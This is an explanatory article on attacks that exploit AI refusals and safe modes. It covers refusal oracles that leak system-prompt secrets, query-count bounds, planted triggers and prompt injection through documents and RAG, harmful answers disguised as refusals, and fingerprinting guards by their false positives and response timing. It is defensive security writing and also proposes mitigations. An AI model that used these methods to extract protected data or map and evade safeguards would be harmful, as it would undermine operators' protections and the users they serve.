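# How attackers provoke and exploit the refusals and safe modes of AI models, and how to defend against it

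## What refusals and safe modes are, and how they can be attacked

A refusal is a reply in which an AI model, or the system around it, declines to do what someone asked. Some refusals come from the model itself, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. Others come from a guard, a separate and usually smaller classifier that reads the model's input, output or both, and can block either. When activity looks suspicious, a service may also enter a safe mode, meaning a restricted state such as a block, a paused conversation or a switch to a weaker model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rely on some mixture of these.

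Refusals and safe modes are meant to hold back privileged answers, which are information that the system has but should not give to this user, such as a secret in its instructions, its hidden reasoning or dangerous know-how. Research on attacks has concentrated on jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to answer when it should have refused. Refusals themselves have been studied less as a target, although they are often easy to provoke and see. An attacker can learn from refusals, trigger them on purpose, or disguise harmful text as a refusal.

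### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a nursing student is using a study app that a textbook publisher built on a commercial model. She attaches her lecture notes and asks how snake venom led to captopril, a blood pressure drug. The question is harmless, but it is close to a subject that AI companies watch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril as an example of how hard it is to tell beneficial biology from harmful, since scientists developed the drug by isolating venom components that sharply lower blood pressure.

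The app always puts a system prompt before the question. This contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The publisher's system prompt might tell the model to stick to the course, and it might contain the answers to this week's quiz with an instruction not to reveal them. After the system prompt, the app adds the earlier turns of the conversation, the lecture notes and anything it has looked up.

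An input guard usually reads this material first. In the design described in *SelfGrader* (2026), the guard judges the request before the model runs, and if it blocks the request, the system returns a fixed message without calling the model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) distinguishes classifiers, which compute a harm score and compare it with a threshold, from guards that are themselves language models and write an analysis before the verdict "allow" or "block". The filter described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels of severity, and operators can add detectors for other things, such as jailbreak attempts.

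A guard can check only the input it receives. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The student's notes could therefore set off a guard even if her question would not. Other guards miss whole types of input. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to two text-only guards, first as text and then as pictures of the same words. The guards blocked 100 and 81 of the text requests but none of the pictures. A third guard, which could read images, blocked 99 in both forms. The text-only guards passed every picture, including the harmless ones, because the pictures never reached them.

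If the input guard lets the request through, the model reads the whole text, including the system prompt, and may itself refuse. Its refusal is ordinary prose, so it can give a reason, offer something else, or answer half of the question. Some secrets are protected only by the model's training to refuse. For example, a guard that looks for hate speech or weapons won't flag a quiz answer, so it won't stop the model from giving a student the answer key.

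The output guard comes last and reads what the model has written. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a second stage that filters, changes or rejects the model's draft. Many services show an answer as the model produces it, so their guards have to work while the text is already appearing. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, when one of Google's filters blocks an answer, it removes the text and gives the model no feedback. The output guard may also be absent. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error note in a field that the developer has to check.

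From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a guard or the model behind it refused a request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests to two open models behind the same text guard and counted each layer's refusals separately. Out of every 100 requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced less than half of the refusals, though a results table would have credited it with all of them. They could separate the two because they knew the exact wording of the guard's fixed message. Someone probing a stranger's system doesn't know that wording, and *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) examines how to identify which layer refused from the system's behaviour.

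### How the request can end

The student may get a full answer, a refusal from the model, or a block, which appears as a stock message or an error. If an output guard stops the answer after it has started, she gets only part of it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat such output as incomplete and discard it.

A service may also use fallback, passing a flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. If automatic switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again or manually send it unchanged to a weaker model.

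Some safe modes last beyond the request that triggered them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that developers can temporarily lose access to certain models if enough of their traffic is suspicious. If an app gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned; otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation, including people who never sent anything suspicious.

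### What shows from outside

Wording is the clearest signal of whether a guard or the model refused, because a guard's stock message is the same every time, while a model's refusal varies with the request. Notices can also reveal something about the account. OpenAI has used one that offers a retry with a faster but less capable model, and an older one that told users their conversations had multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk.

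Developers, who reach the model through a programming interface (API), see more. When one of Anthropic's guards stops a request, the response includes the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as cyber, biology or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from refusals by the model itself, which arrive as ordinary text, and from failed input checks, which arrive as errors, so developers can tell whether the guard or the model refused. Microsoft returns an error if its filter rejects the prompt and a "content_filter" mark if it cuts the answer. The error codes in Google's *Safety settings* distinguish between a suspected jailbreak, prohibited content and a blocklist match.

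When Google's cloud platform blocks an answer, it may also return a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm. Google says these are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample response shows eight. The adjustable filters are off by default on recent models, and no scores are returned when they are off. When they are on, a score helps someone testing the filter much more than a yes or no, because it shows whether a change of wording brought the text closer to the threshold.

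Response time can also reveal that a safety check ran or a model declined. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can slow a response, and that a notice about one does not mean the user has broken the rules. With Anthropic's fallback, if the first model declines before writing anything, the wait for the first words includes the time that attempt took.

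Anthropic now labels every fallback response with the name of the model that answered. One safeguard on Claude Fable 5, a top Anthropic model, was at first invisible to users, but in June 2026 the company apologised and replaced it with a visible fallback, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covers a similar complaint from paying users about ChatGPT moving conversations on sensitive topics to a more conservative mode. Honest users have good reason to want to know which model they are talking to, but an attacker can use the same label to learn that a safeguard was triggered.

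The publisher decides how much of this the student sees, and its app may show the same apology for every status code. An attacker with their own developer account can read the codes directly, at least for the provider's standard guards.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless request that the system refuses or blocks. A false negative is a harmful request or answer that it lets through. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because most guards compute a score and block whatever scores above a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the ranges overlap, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask for the same thing in the same words. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more requests of both kinds. Google lets developers choose the threshold through settings named "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most".

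The trade-off between stopping harmful requests and allowing harmless ones gets worse when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard catches 99 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones, so roughly 99 in every 100 blocks will be mistakes. Raising the threshold until the guard flags only 0.1% of harmless requests reduces the mistaken blocks to about 1,000, but some of the 99 harmful requests will then get through.

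Anthropic made this choice openly with Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch, expecting many false positives, because it judged that a single bad miss could be catastrophic. The blocked questions included what the company calls a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. In August 2026 it rewrote the guard's rules, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Better training can in principle reduce both false positives and misses, which moving a threshold cannot do. Anthropic says it verified that the new guard still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no matching figure for misses. Fable 5 should now answer the student's captopril question, which would probably have gone to a weaker model at launch.

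### The attacker who asks and the attacker who only writes

Some attackers are users who type the requests, see the replies and any signals that come with them, and can try again with a small change. They also leave a record on an account that the provider can charge, limit or close.

Other attackers never talk to the system directly. They write a web page, CV, email or source file and wait for somebody else's AI model to read it. They usually see no reply and may get only one attempt, but the model is running on the victim's account, so the victim gets any refusal. Microsoft has separate detectors for attacks by users ("user prompt attacks") and attacks through documents ("indirect attacks").

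The best-known technique for the second position is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling the hiring system to approve the candidate. The technique works because the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Detectors and special training add that distinction imperfectly. SC Media reported that prompt injection still ranks first in the 2026 list of risks to language model applications from the security project OWASP.

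A planted trigger is text that someone places in a request, file or web page to cause a refusal. It requires less than prompt injection does, because a guard only has to flag the text and the model doesn't have to obey it. An injected instruction that the model doesn't follow may still work as a trigger if a detector spots it and blocks the whole request.

Many systems are more exposed to attack because they use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds the best matches to the model's input. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can put text in front of the model when a different person asks a question. Blocks in such a system are also hard to trace. The forum post *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG* describes a case from May 2025, when a developer was running Polish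 banking questions through a retrieval system on Microsoft's service. A question about capital ties between companies that share credit risk was blocked as a jailbreak. The error message listed "the prompt" as the cause, which in a retrieval system means the question and the retrieved passages together.

### Three aims, and the ordinary jailbreak

| Aim | What the attacker relies on | Harmless example |
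|---|---|---|
| Learn from a refusal | The system refuses some guesses and answers others | A party-game assistant keeps a secret word. It chats about every guess except the right one, which it declines to discuss. |
| Cause a refusal | A guard or model reacts to planted text | Someone adds an alarming but meaningless paragraph to a shared recipe file, and the kitchen assistant declines to read the recipe out. |
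| Get harmful content past a check because it resembles a refusal | The check takes the sound of a refusal as a sign of safety | An assistant with orders not to spoil a film apologises, then names the murderer. The check finds the apology and records a refusal. |

The party-game assistant is a refusal oracle, a system whose pattern of refusing and answering lets an attacker test guesses about something hidden. The hidden thing may be a secret in the system prompt or the guard's own rules, which Yao and colleagues tried to copy using only the guard's visible decisions. Something similar to the spoiled film example also happens with real guards. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that adding common refusal phrases to harmful answers can flip a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

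An ordinary jailbreak tries to prevent refusals, so developers who test against jailbreaks tend to count each refusal as a success. Counting this way is a mistake in all three rows of the table, because there the refusal itself leaks the secret, does the damage or hides the harmful text. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) explain in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* that jailbreaks exploit a safeguard's false negatives, while their own attack exploits its false positives to deny service to legitimate users. A developer who responds to jailbreaks by lowering the safeguard's threshold for flagging text will therefore tend to make planted triggers easier to write.

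## Refusals that reveal protected data

Suppose the publisher of the study app finds that students have been getting quiz answers out of it, and adds an output guard that blocks any reply stating a correct answer. The guard never makes a mistake. A student stuck on a question with four options asks about each in turn. The replies that A and B are wrong go through, because neither states the answer. The guard blocks the reply about C, so the student knows that the answer is C, although the app never displayed it.

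A guard can leak a secret if its decisions depend on the secret and the attacker can choose the questions and see which replies get through. The attacker can then learn the answer to a yes/no question about the secret from each decision.

Suto's *Block Means Yes*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026, applies this argument to AI agents, which may have secrets in their prompts, tools or retrieved documents. Suto points out that the secret need not appear in the guard's own rules. A guard might follow a general rule against revealing passwords, but the reply it checks depends on the secret, so its decision does too. Suto has published only an abstract, which explains why the attack should work but reports no models, tests or success rates.

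### The padding oracle

Suto compares the leak to a padding oracle, a weakness that cryptographers have known about since 2002. Many encryption systems work on blocks of a fixed size, often 16 bytes, so the sender fills the last block with extra bytes in a set pattern, called padding. The receiving server decrypts the message and checks the pattern. Some servers return a distinctive error if the pattern is wrong.

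Someone who has intercepted an encrypted message can alter it slightly, send it to the server and see whether a padding error comes back. Each attempt tests a guess about one byte of the original text. A byte has 256 possible values, so it takes at most about 256 attempts to reveal one byte and about 4,000 to reveal a block of 16. Guessing the whole block at once could take 2¹²⁸ attempts. The attacker can do this without learning the key or receiving any decrypted text from the server.

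With an AI system, the block message takes the place of the padding error. A padding check gives the same result for the same message every time, though, while models and guards often treat the same request differently on different occasions. The standard defense against padding attacks is for servers to check each message for tampering before decrypting it, so that altered messages never reach the padding check. This defense doesn't carry over to language models, because each of an attacker's questions may look like an ordinary one.

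### How many answers it takes to find a secret

Fourteen error-free yes/no answers are enough to identify a four-digit code with 10,000 equally likely values. Each answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 13 answers can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 values, while 14 can distinguish 16,384. In information theory, one bit is the information in an error-free answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, and the code contains log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

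An attacker can't always ask evenly balanced questions, and the number of answers needed depends heavily on what the guard reacts to.

| What each block or pass reveals | Answers needed for a four-digit code |
|---|---|
| Whether one guess at the whole code is right | About 5,000 on average, 9,999 at most |
| Whether one guess at a single digit is right | About 22 on average, 36 at most |
| Whether the code is in a chosen half of the remaining values | 14 at most |

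A guard that blocks only the complete code therefore leaks it slowly. A seemingly stricter guard that also blocks parts of the code leaks it faster, because the attacker can guess the code one digit at a time, as in the padding attack.

Real refusals contain errors. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time, at random. Each answer then carries 1 − H(0.1) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that an error rate of p introduces. H(0.1) is about 0.47, which leaves about 0.53 bits per answer and raises the minimum to 13.3 / 0.53, or about 25 answers. Only ideal questioning gets close to that. A simpler method is to ask each of the 14 questions seven times and take the majority answer, which requires 98 answers and recovers the whole code about 96% of the time. This works only if the errors vary between attempts, because repeating a question can't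 correct a mistake the guard makes every time.

These errors are the guard's false positives and false negatives, so a more accurate guard is also a better oracle. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the minimum from about 25 answers to about 15. Deliberately making the guard unreliable would be a poor defence, because even a 30% error rate would raise the minimum to only about 112 answers, and a guard that inaccurate would be of little use.

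### Kaneko and Baldwin's bound

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a general formula for the number of queries an attack needs:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

N is the number of queries, and ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, such as 0.01. T is the target, which is what the attacker wants to find out. Z is what the attacker sees after one query, such as a block, an answer or the model's visible reasoning. I(Z;T) is the mutual information between Z and T, which is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. It is zero if the attacker would see the same thing whatever T was. If the attacker can adapt each query to earlier replies, I(Z;T) must be the value for the most revealing query available.

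The formula is a better guide to how the number of queries grows than to the exact minimum. If ε is 0.01 and each query leaks one bit, it gives a minimum of seven queries. That is correct but too low to be useful for a four-digit code, which needs 14. It is wrong for a secret with only two possible values, because one error-free answer reveals the secret. The error is in the last step of the proof, which replaces the information the attacker needs, never more than one bit for a yes/no secret, with log₂(1/ε), which has no upper limit. When answers are noisy, the formula correctly shows that halving the leak doubles the number of queries, and that the number rises only slowly as the attacker demands more certainty.

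The paper also has a version for a secret with K possible values, which suits passwords and codes better:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

For the four-digit code, K is 10,000. With ε at 0.01 and 0.53 bits per answer, the formula gives 23 queries. This is fewer than the 25 calculated earlier because the formula allows for some failures and includes a small correction that makes it less strict.

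Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers and recover text that they had trained the models to forget. They used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the harmful answers. The attacker saw the answer alone or with the model's reasoning, the numerical scores behind its choice of words (logits), or both. The researchers estimated the leak with neural networks and counted queries up to a limit of 2,000.

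When attackers could see only the model's answer, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding the logits reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to each reply, doubling the information each reply leaked roughly halved the number of queries on every model, as the formula predicts. Attacks that reworded the same request without using the replies needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern. Much of the danger therefore comes from letting an attacker learn from one answer before asking the next.

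None of these experiments used a guard's blocks as the signal, so they don't measure how quickly an attacker can extract a secret through a refusal oracle. A bare block or pass can carry at most one bit, while visible reasoning can contain the secret itself. An operator can hide the reasoning and the logits, but users will usually still notice when they don't get an answer.

### Refusal oracles in real models

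Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, came across a refusal oracle while testing whether models could be talked into revealing a secret. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with instructions to protect it and not to confirm or deny guesses. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code from each model. It succeeded with 296, failed with 50 and couldn't test the other 17. The 50 models that didn't reveal it included many recent ones from the leading companies, as well as Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro.

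The researchers then looked for clues to the code in MiMo's refusals. They gave MiMo and two other models a harmless copying task in which the text sometimes contained the code's first three characters. Each figure below is the number of refusals in 20 attempts.

| Model | No part of the code | First three characters | Same characters, first letter in the wrong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
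| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MiMo had not revealed the code in any direct attempt to extract it, but its refusals still confirmed part of it. DeepSeek's refusals depended on whether the first letter was a capital. For both models, a refusal was strong evidence that the guess was right, while a completed task was only weak evidence that it was wrong. If the measured rates are accurate and half of an attacker's guesses are right, each attempt would yield about 0.31 bits of information from DeepSeek and 0.24 from MiMo.

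A real attacker's guesses would be right far less often, since three letters or digits can be combined in 238,328 ways. Serpa and colleagues tested only one fragment of one code and didn't recover the rest. Twenty attempts are also too few to rule out false alarms, because a model that refused harmless lists 14% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of refusing none of the 20. The experiment shows that two of the three models reacted to the secret, but not whether anyone could extract a whole code this way at a reasonable cost.

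### Refusals that explain too much

In two published examples, MiMo copied all but one of 26 listed items and explained that the missing item overlapped with information it had to keep confidential. Copying the other items and giving a reason made the refusal more helpful but also more revealing. Singling out one item from 26 can convey up to 4.7 bits, whereas a flat refusal conveys at most one.

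A refusal can contain the protected data itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examined what models wrote when protected data was already in their context. Of 895 attempts to extract it, 52 produced a final answer containing a protected value, and three of the nine setups never leaked. In 27 of those 52 answers, the model quoted the value while refusing to provide it. Such refusals made up only about 3% of all attempts, but a developer who counted every refusal as a successful defense would have missed more than half of the leaks.

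Another experiment in 2026 tried longer conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models recognised and refused attempts to manipulate them into revealing data that their system prompts told them to protect, but the data leaked in 11 of 12 conversations. It got out in three ways:

- A model disclosed data outright when it was unclear whether the person had the authority to see it.
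- A model explained why it was refusing, and the explanation confirmed that a guess was right.
- Refusals accumulated, so that the attacker could work out the protected data from what the model would and wouldn't discuss.

Longer conversations leaked more, so the researchers tested whether length itself was the cause. Filling the models' context with up to 843,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single turn did not weaken their resistance in more than 90 calls. Nor did 300 turns of neutral conversation, which came to 210,000 tokens. But 300 turns of persuasion broke down their resistance completely, at only 44,000 tokens. The persuasion worked only when it formed a coherent story. Persuasive messages mixed at random into the conversation had no effect, even when they made up 75% of it.

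These controls are good evidence against length as the explanation, but the headline figure comes from very few conversations. Even if all 12 were independent, 11 leaks would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The conversations probably weren't fully independent, because they came from only three models. The figure also combines all three kinds of leak, including outright disclosure, which isn't a refusal, so it doesn't measure the chance that an explanation will confirm a secret.

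A model's reasoning, like its explanations, can reveal protected data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, protected personal records appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when the reasoning was included. Telling models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. A guard that checks only the final answer would miss records that appear only in the reasoning, and anyone who can see the reasoning can read them even if the model refuses in its answer.

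### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

The most reliable remedy is not to give the model the secret. Serpa and colleagues recommend that operators put nothing in the system prompt that they wouldn't want users to see. The publisher could store the quiz answers in a separate grading program, which would mark students' work after they submit it. The model would then have no answers to reveal, however its guard behaved.

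The program can still act as an oracle if it reveals whether a guess is right, as any login page does. But it can accept only complete guesses and count them exactly. Three guesses at a four-digit code have a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, whereas three well-chosen yes/no questions to a language model would cut the 10,000 possibilities to 1,250.

Lee and Lee measured the benefit in a system for exchanging trade documents. When instructions in the prompt were the only protection, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When a program applied the restrictions to the model's tool calls, protected fields reached the model in none of them. However, the program worked only on named fields, so protected values stored anywhere else got through in all seven cases that tested this.

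Some work also can't be done without sensitive data. An assistant that summarises medical letters has to read them, and an agent that answers email sees whatever people write in it. A developer can limit such a system to the records needed for the current task and to the people allowed to see them, but can't remove all sensitive data from its context. Serpa and colleagues also advise checking outputs outside the model, which is sensible because so many models revealed the code when asked. But if the secret stays in the context, a visible output check recreates the oracle that Suto describes.

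### Refusing to confirm guesses

A model can confirm a guess even when it has been told not to. MiMo and DeepSeek both had that instruction, but they refused when a guess was correct, which confirmed it. To reveal nothing, the system has to respond in the same way whether the guess is right or wrong. In Kaneko and Baldwin's terms, I(Z;T) is then zero, and asking more questions doesn't help the attacker.

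Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in the copying task by copying everything, including the fragment of the code. Repeating the user's own text reveals nothing if the model always does it. A system could also refuse every request that contains a guess, right or wrong. An input guard could apply this rule without access to the secret, so its decisions couldn't depend on the secret. But the rule would cause false positives, because the guard would also turn away people who had an innocent reason to mention a code or a name. It is harder to keep an output guard's decisions independent of the secret, because the draft it reads may already depend on the secret.

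Stricter instructions can make the problem worse. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number to protect, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then asked for ordinary things, such as lists of numbers, and trained a second model to infer the secret from the replies. For four-digit secrets, it recovered the whole number from Claude Opus 4.6 82% of the time, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at that length.

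The researchers attribute the leak to the model avoiding the number it was told to protect, which leaves a gap in its output. When the context held several numbers of the same length, they could recover only the protected one. On Claude Opus 4.6, a brief instruction to keep the secret let the attacker identify about 5% of digits, no better than guessing, while a long and emphatic policy raised this to 64%. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording. A refusal policy can evidently leak a value even when the model refuses nothing, though the attacker has to know the secret's length and collect many replies from the same model beforehand.

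### Limiting questions about one value

The arithmetic also helps in choosing how many questions to allow. After m error-free yes/no answers, an attacker can narrow a secret with K equally likely values down to one of 2ᵐ groups, so the best possible chance of guessing it correctly is 2ᵐ/K. For the four-digit code, that chance is 0.3% after five answers, 10% after ten, and 82% after 13. A limit of five questions would therefore protect the code fairly well, but ten would be too many.

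A system can safely answer more questions about a longer secret. The 16-character code that Serpa and colleagues used contains about 95 bits, so it would still be impractical to guess after 50 perfectly accurate yes/no answers. But a single answer reveals whether a patient has a certain disease, so limiting the number of questions can't protect that kind of fact unless the limit is zero.

The limit is hard to enforce because the system has to recognise when differently worded questions concern the same value, even if they come from separate conversations or accounts. Monitoring blocks is a partial solution. Datadog's *Data exfiltration attempts* describes a rule that raises an alert when an AI service blocks repeated attempts to extract data within a short time. An attacker who halves the possibilities with each question would trigger about seven blocks while finding a four-digit code, and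 such a rule might catch this if the questions came close together. However, it would not count the questions the service answered, which reveal just as much as the ones it blocked.

An operator who spots an attack on a password or code can replace it, which makes what the attacker has learned useless. Nobody can replace a diagnosis or a home address, so the limit on requests for such data has to take effect before the attacker gets an answer. It also has to cover requests that don't mention the secret, like those Fairoze and colleagues used.

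## Refusals that reveal how the safeguard works

Limiting questions about a password doesn't keep the guard's own rules secret, because every block or pass also depends on those rules. Someone who sends enough varied requests can learn what kind of safeguard a system has, where it sits in the system and roughly which requests it blocks. But each verdict reveals at most one bit, and a guard's rules are far more complicated than a four-digit code, so attackers generally learn only an approximation of them.

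### Why it matters which layer refused

To get past a guard, an attacker looks for harmful text that the classifier scores too low, whereas getting past a model's training involves trying to change how the model understands the request or the instructions around it. Hackett and Garraghan point out that automated attacks adjust each attempt in response to the last refusal, so an attacker who misjudges which layer refused wastes queries on the wrong defence.

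Developers can make the same mistake. The text-only guards that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked no pictures, but the model behind one of them refused 91 out of 100 by itself. That system looked almost as safe as one with an image-reading guard, which had 100 refusals. With a more compliant model, about 60% of the requests got harmful answers with or without a text-only guard, compared with 2% with an image-reading guard. A developer who trusted the count of refusals and later switched models could lose the protection without changing the guard.

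### Telling a guard's block from a model's refusal

Hackett and Garraghan combine the signals an outsider can observe: the HTTP response, the wording and the timing. The HTTP response alone isn't enough to identify a block, because some systems send a block as an apology with the usual success code. Timing helps because an input guard's block usually arrives sooner than an answer.

A blocked request can get a much faster response than an answered one. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a tool for analysing security logs, in which each safety check is a separate call to a language model. A request that the input check blocks needs one call and takes about half a second. A request that passes needs three calls, for the input check, the answer and the output check, and takes about 10 to 15 seconds. A block by the output check would also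 need all three calls, so its speed wouldn't distinguish it from an answer.

Hackett and Garraghan's method uses 40 prompts. Ten are harmless and establish how the system normally responds. The other 30 contain ten prompt injections, ten jailbreaks and ten toxic texts, chosen to trigger a guard without making the model itself refuse. Statistical tests then show whether the responses to each group differ from the normal ones by more than chance. The signals that change form a fingerprint of the guard's blocks, and the groups that caused the change indicate what the guard detects.

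In tests on 162 configurations, which combined nine guards, six ways of reporting a block and three models, the method detected a guard every time and raised no false alarms on systems without one. Among simpler methods, web signals alone found 67% of the guards, as one would expect if four of the six ways of reporting a block were visible in those signals. A language model that read the replies found 86%, but it also reported a guard in a third of the systems that had none. Timing was useful only as supporting evidence, because a model without a guard sometimes writes shorter replies to malicious prompts too.

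The perfect score across 162 tests is less conclusive than it looks, because the tests all use the same nine guards. A method that misses up to a third of all guards could still succeed on all nine. The tests also cover only six ways of reporting a block, and an operator might disguise a block in other ways.

Detecting a guard is easier than deciding whether it caused a particular refusal. Hackett and Garraghan tested the second task on 100 new prompts and reported an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines two measures:

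F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of refusals labelled as guard blocks that were guard blocks. Recall (R) is the share of all guard blocks that received the label. If a system produces 50 guard blocks and 50 model refusals, and the method labels 50 of these 100 responses as guard blocks, 49 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 98%.

F1 gives no credit for recognising the model's refusals, so what a score means depends on the mix of guard blocks and model refusals. With 50 of each, calling every refusal a guard block would score 67%. With 90 guard blocks and 10 model refusals, the same rule would score 95%. A score of 98% is therefore much more impressive if the mix is even. The method separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly for five of the nine guards.

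### Identifying a guard by its mistakes

An attacker who knows that a guard exists may want to know which one it is, because many operators use open guards that anyone can download. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, identify guards by their false positives, which differ from one guard to another. The researchers used a computer search to find text that one candidate guard would flag but other guards and the model would accept. A system that refuses this text about as often as the candidate does is probably using that guard or one derived from it. They measure the match as follows:

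match score = (min(r, rₜ) / rₜ)²

Here r is the share of the texts that the system refuses, and rₜ is the share that the candidate guard flags when the researchers run it directly. A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so the system must refuse texts at least 71% as often as the candidate flags them.

Yang and colleagues tested for four candidate guards, WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, on systems with ten different guards and one with none. The method identified all four candidates correctly every time, whether the guard was reading inputs or outputs. Further training didn't hide a guard's origin, since two guards built from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for LlamaGuard. But closely related versions can be hard to tell apart, as when LlamaGuard 3, used as an output guard, scored 0.44 on the test for LlamaGuard 2, not far below the cut-off.

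The method requires a copy of the candidate guard, so it can't identify the private guards of the large AI companies. Yang and colleagues also left out filters based on fixed rules. When a candidate matches, though, the attacker can study the guard on their own computer without sending the target another request. A company could use the same test to find out whether someone else is using its guard without permission.

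### Inferring DALL·E's filters from response times

The time a closed system takes to reject a request can reveal how its filters are arranged. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, studied two OpenAI image generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, whose filters OpenAI had only partly described. They reasoned that the further a request gets before it is rejected, the longer the rejection should take to arrive.

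Researchers took 25 words that DALL·E 2 always rejected and made a misspelled version of each. They sent every pair five times and compared the median response times. The system rejected the correctly spelled words within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected the misspelled ones, but more slowly and with more variation in timing. The most likely explanation is that the system first checks a list of banned words, then runs a slower filter, which may compare the prompt's meaning with known harmful content.

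DALL·E 3 is more complicated because a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. Most rejections came within five seconds, but a small second group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a finished image. Villa and colleagues take this as a sign that another filter checks the finished image. DALL·E 3 also sometimes rejected a prompt and then accepted it when they sent it again. A fixed word list alone wouldn't cause this, but a language model that rewrites the prompt differently each time could.

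ChatGPT's website let the researchers time the prompt rewriting and the image generation separately, because it sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser while the model was still writing it. The page never displayed this text. In 362 runs, a cut-off at 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with an F1 score of 0.99. The researchers also collected 40 errors. Those that mentioned the content policy came early, while those that mentioned only a problem generating the image all came after the cut-off. Villa and colleagues suspect that an image filter caused the late errors, although they look like technical faults. The researchers reported the leak to OpenAI in October 2024, and the company acknowledged it three days later.

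They also compared verdicts without timing them. Of 84 prompts sent to both generators, 11 got through DALL·E 2 but not DALL·E 3, and eight did the reverse, so the filters had to be different. Another 19 prompts got through DALL·E 3 even though OpenAI's public moderation service flagged them, and they concluded that DALL·E 3 didn't use that service to check the original prompts. This rules out the service at its public settings, but DALL·E 3 could still have been using the same classifier with a more lenient threshold.

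The timings are better evidence for the order of the filters than for what each one does, which Villa and colleagues inferred partly from earlier research and OpenAI's documents. Knowing the order still helps an attacker, because a slower rejection suggests that a prompt got past more filters. The attacker can then see progress even when every attempt is refused.

### Hiding the signals

An attacker can defeat random delays added to rejections by repeating a request and noting the shortest time, because a late filter still has a longer minimum than an early one. Villa and colleagues suggest instead holding each rejection until a time drawn at random from the system's successful response times, so that rejections take as long as images. They found standard statistical distributions that fitted DALL·E's successful response times well enough to draw from.

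This would make honest users wait longer to learn that the system had refused, often more than ten seconds instead of less than five. It also hides late filters less well than early ones, because it can delay a refusal but can't speed one up. If the system draws a time of ten seconds and the image filter rejects the picture after 12.5 seconds, the reply is already late.

Their second proposal is to store rejected prompts for a limited time and refuse repeats immediately. An attacker would then get only one useful measurement from each prompt, and the time limit would stop a false positive from becoming permanent. But a slightly changed prompt would count as new.

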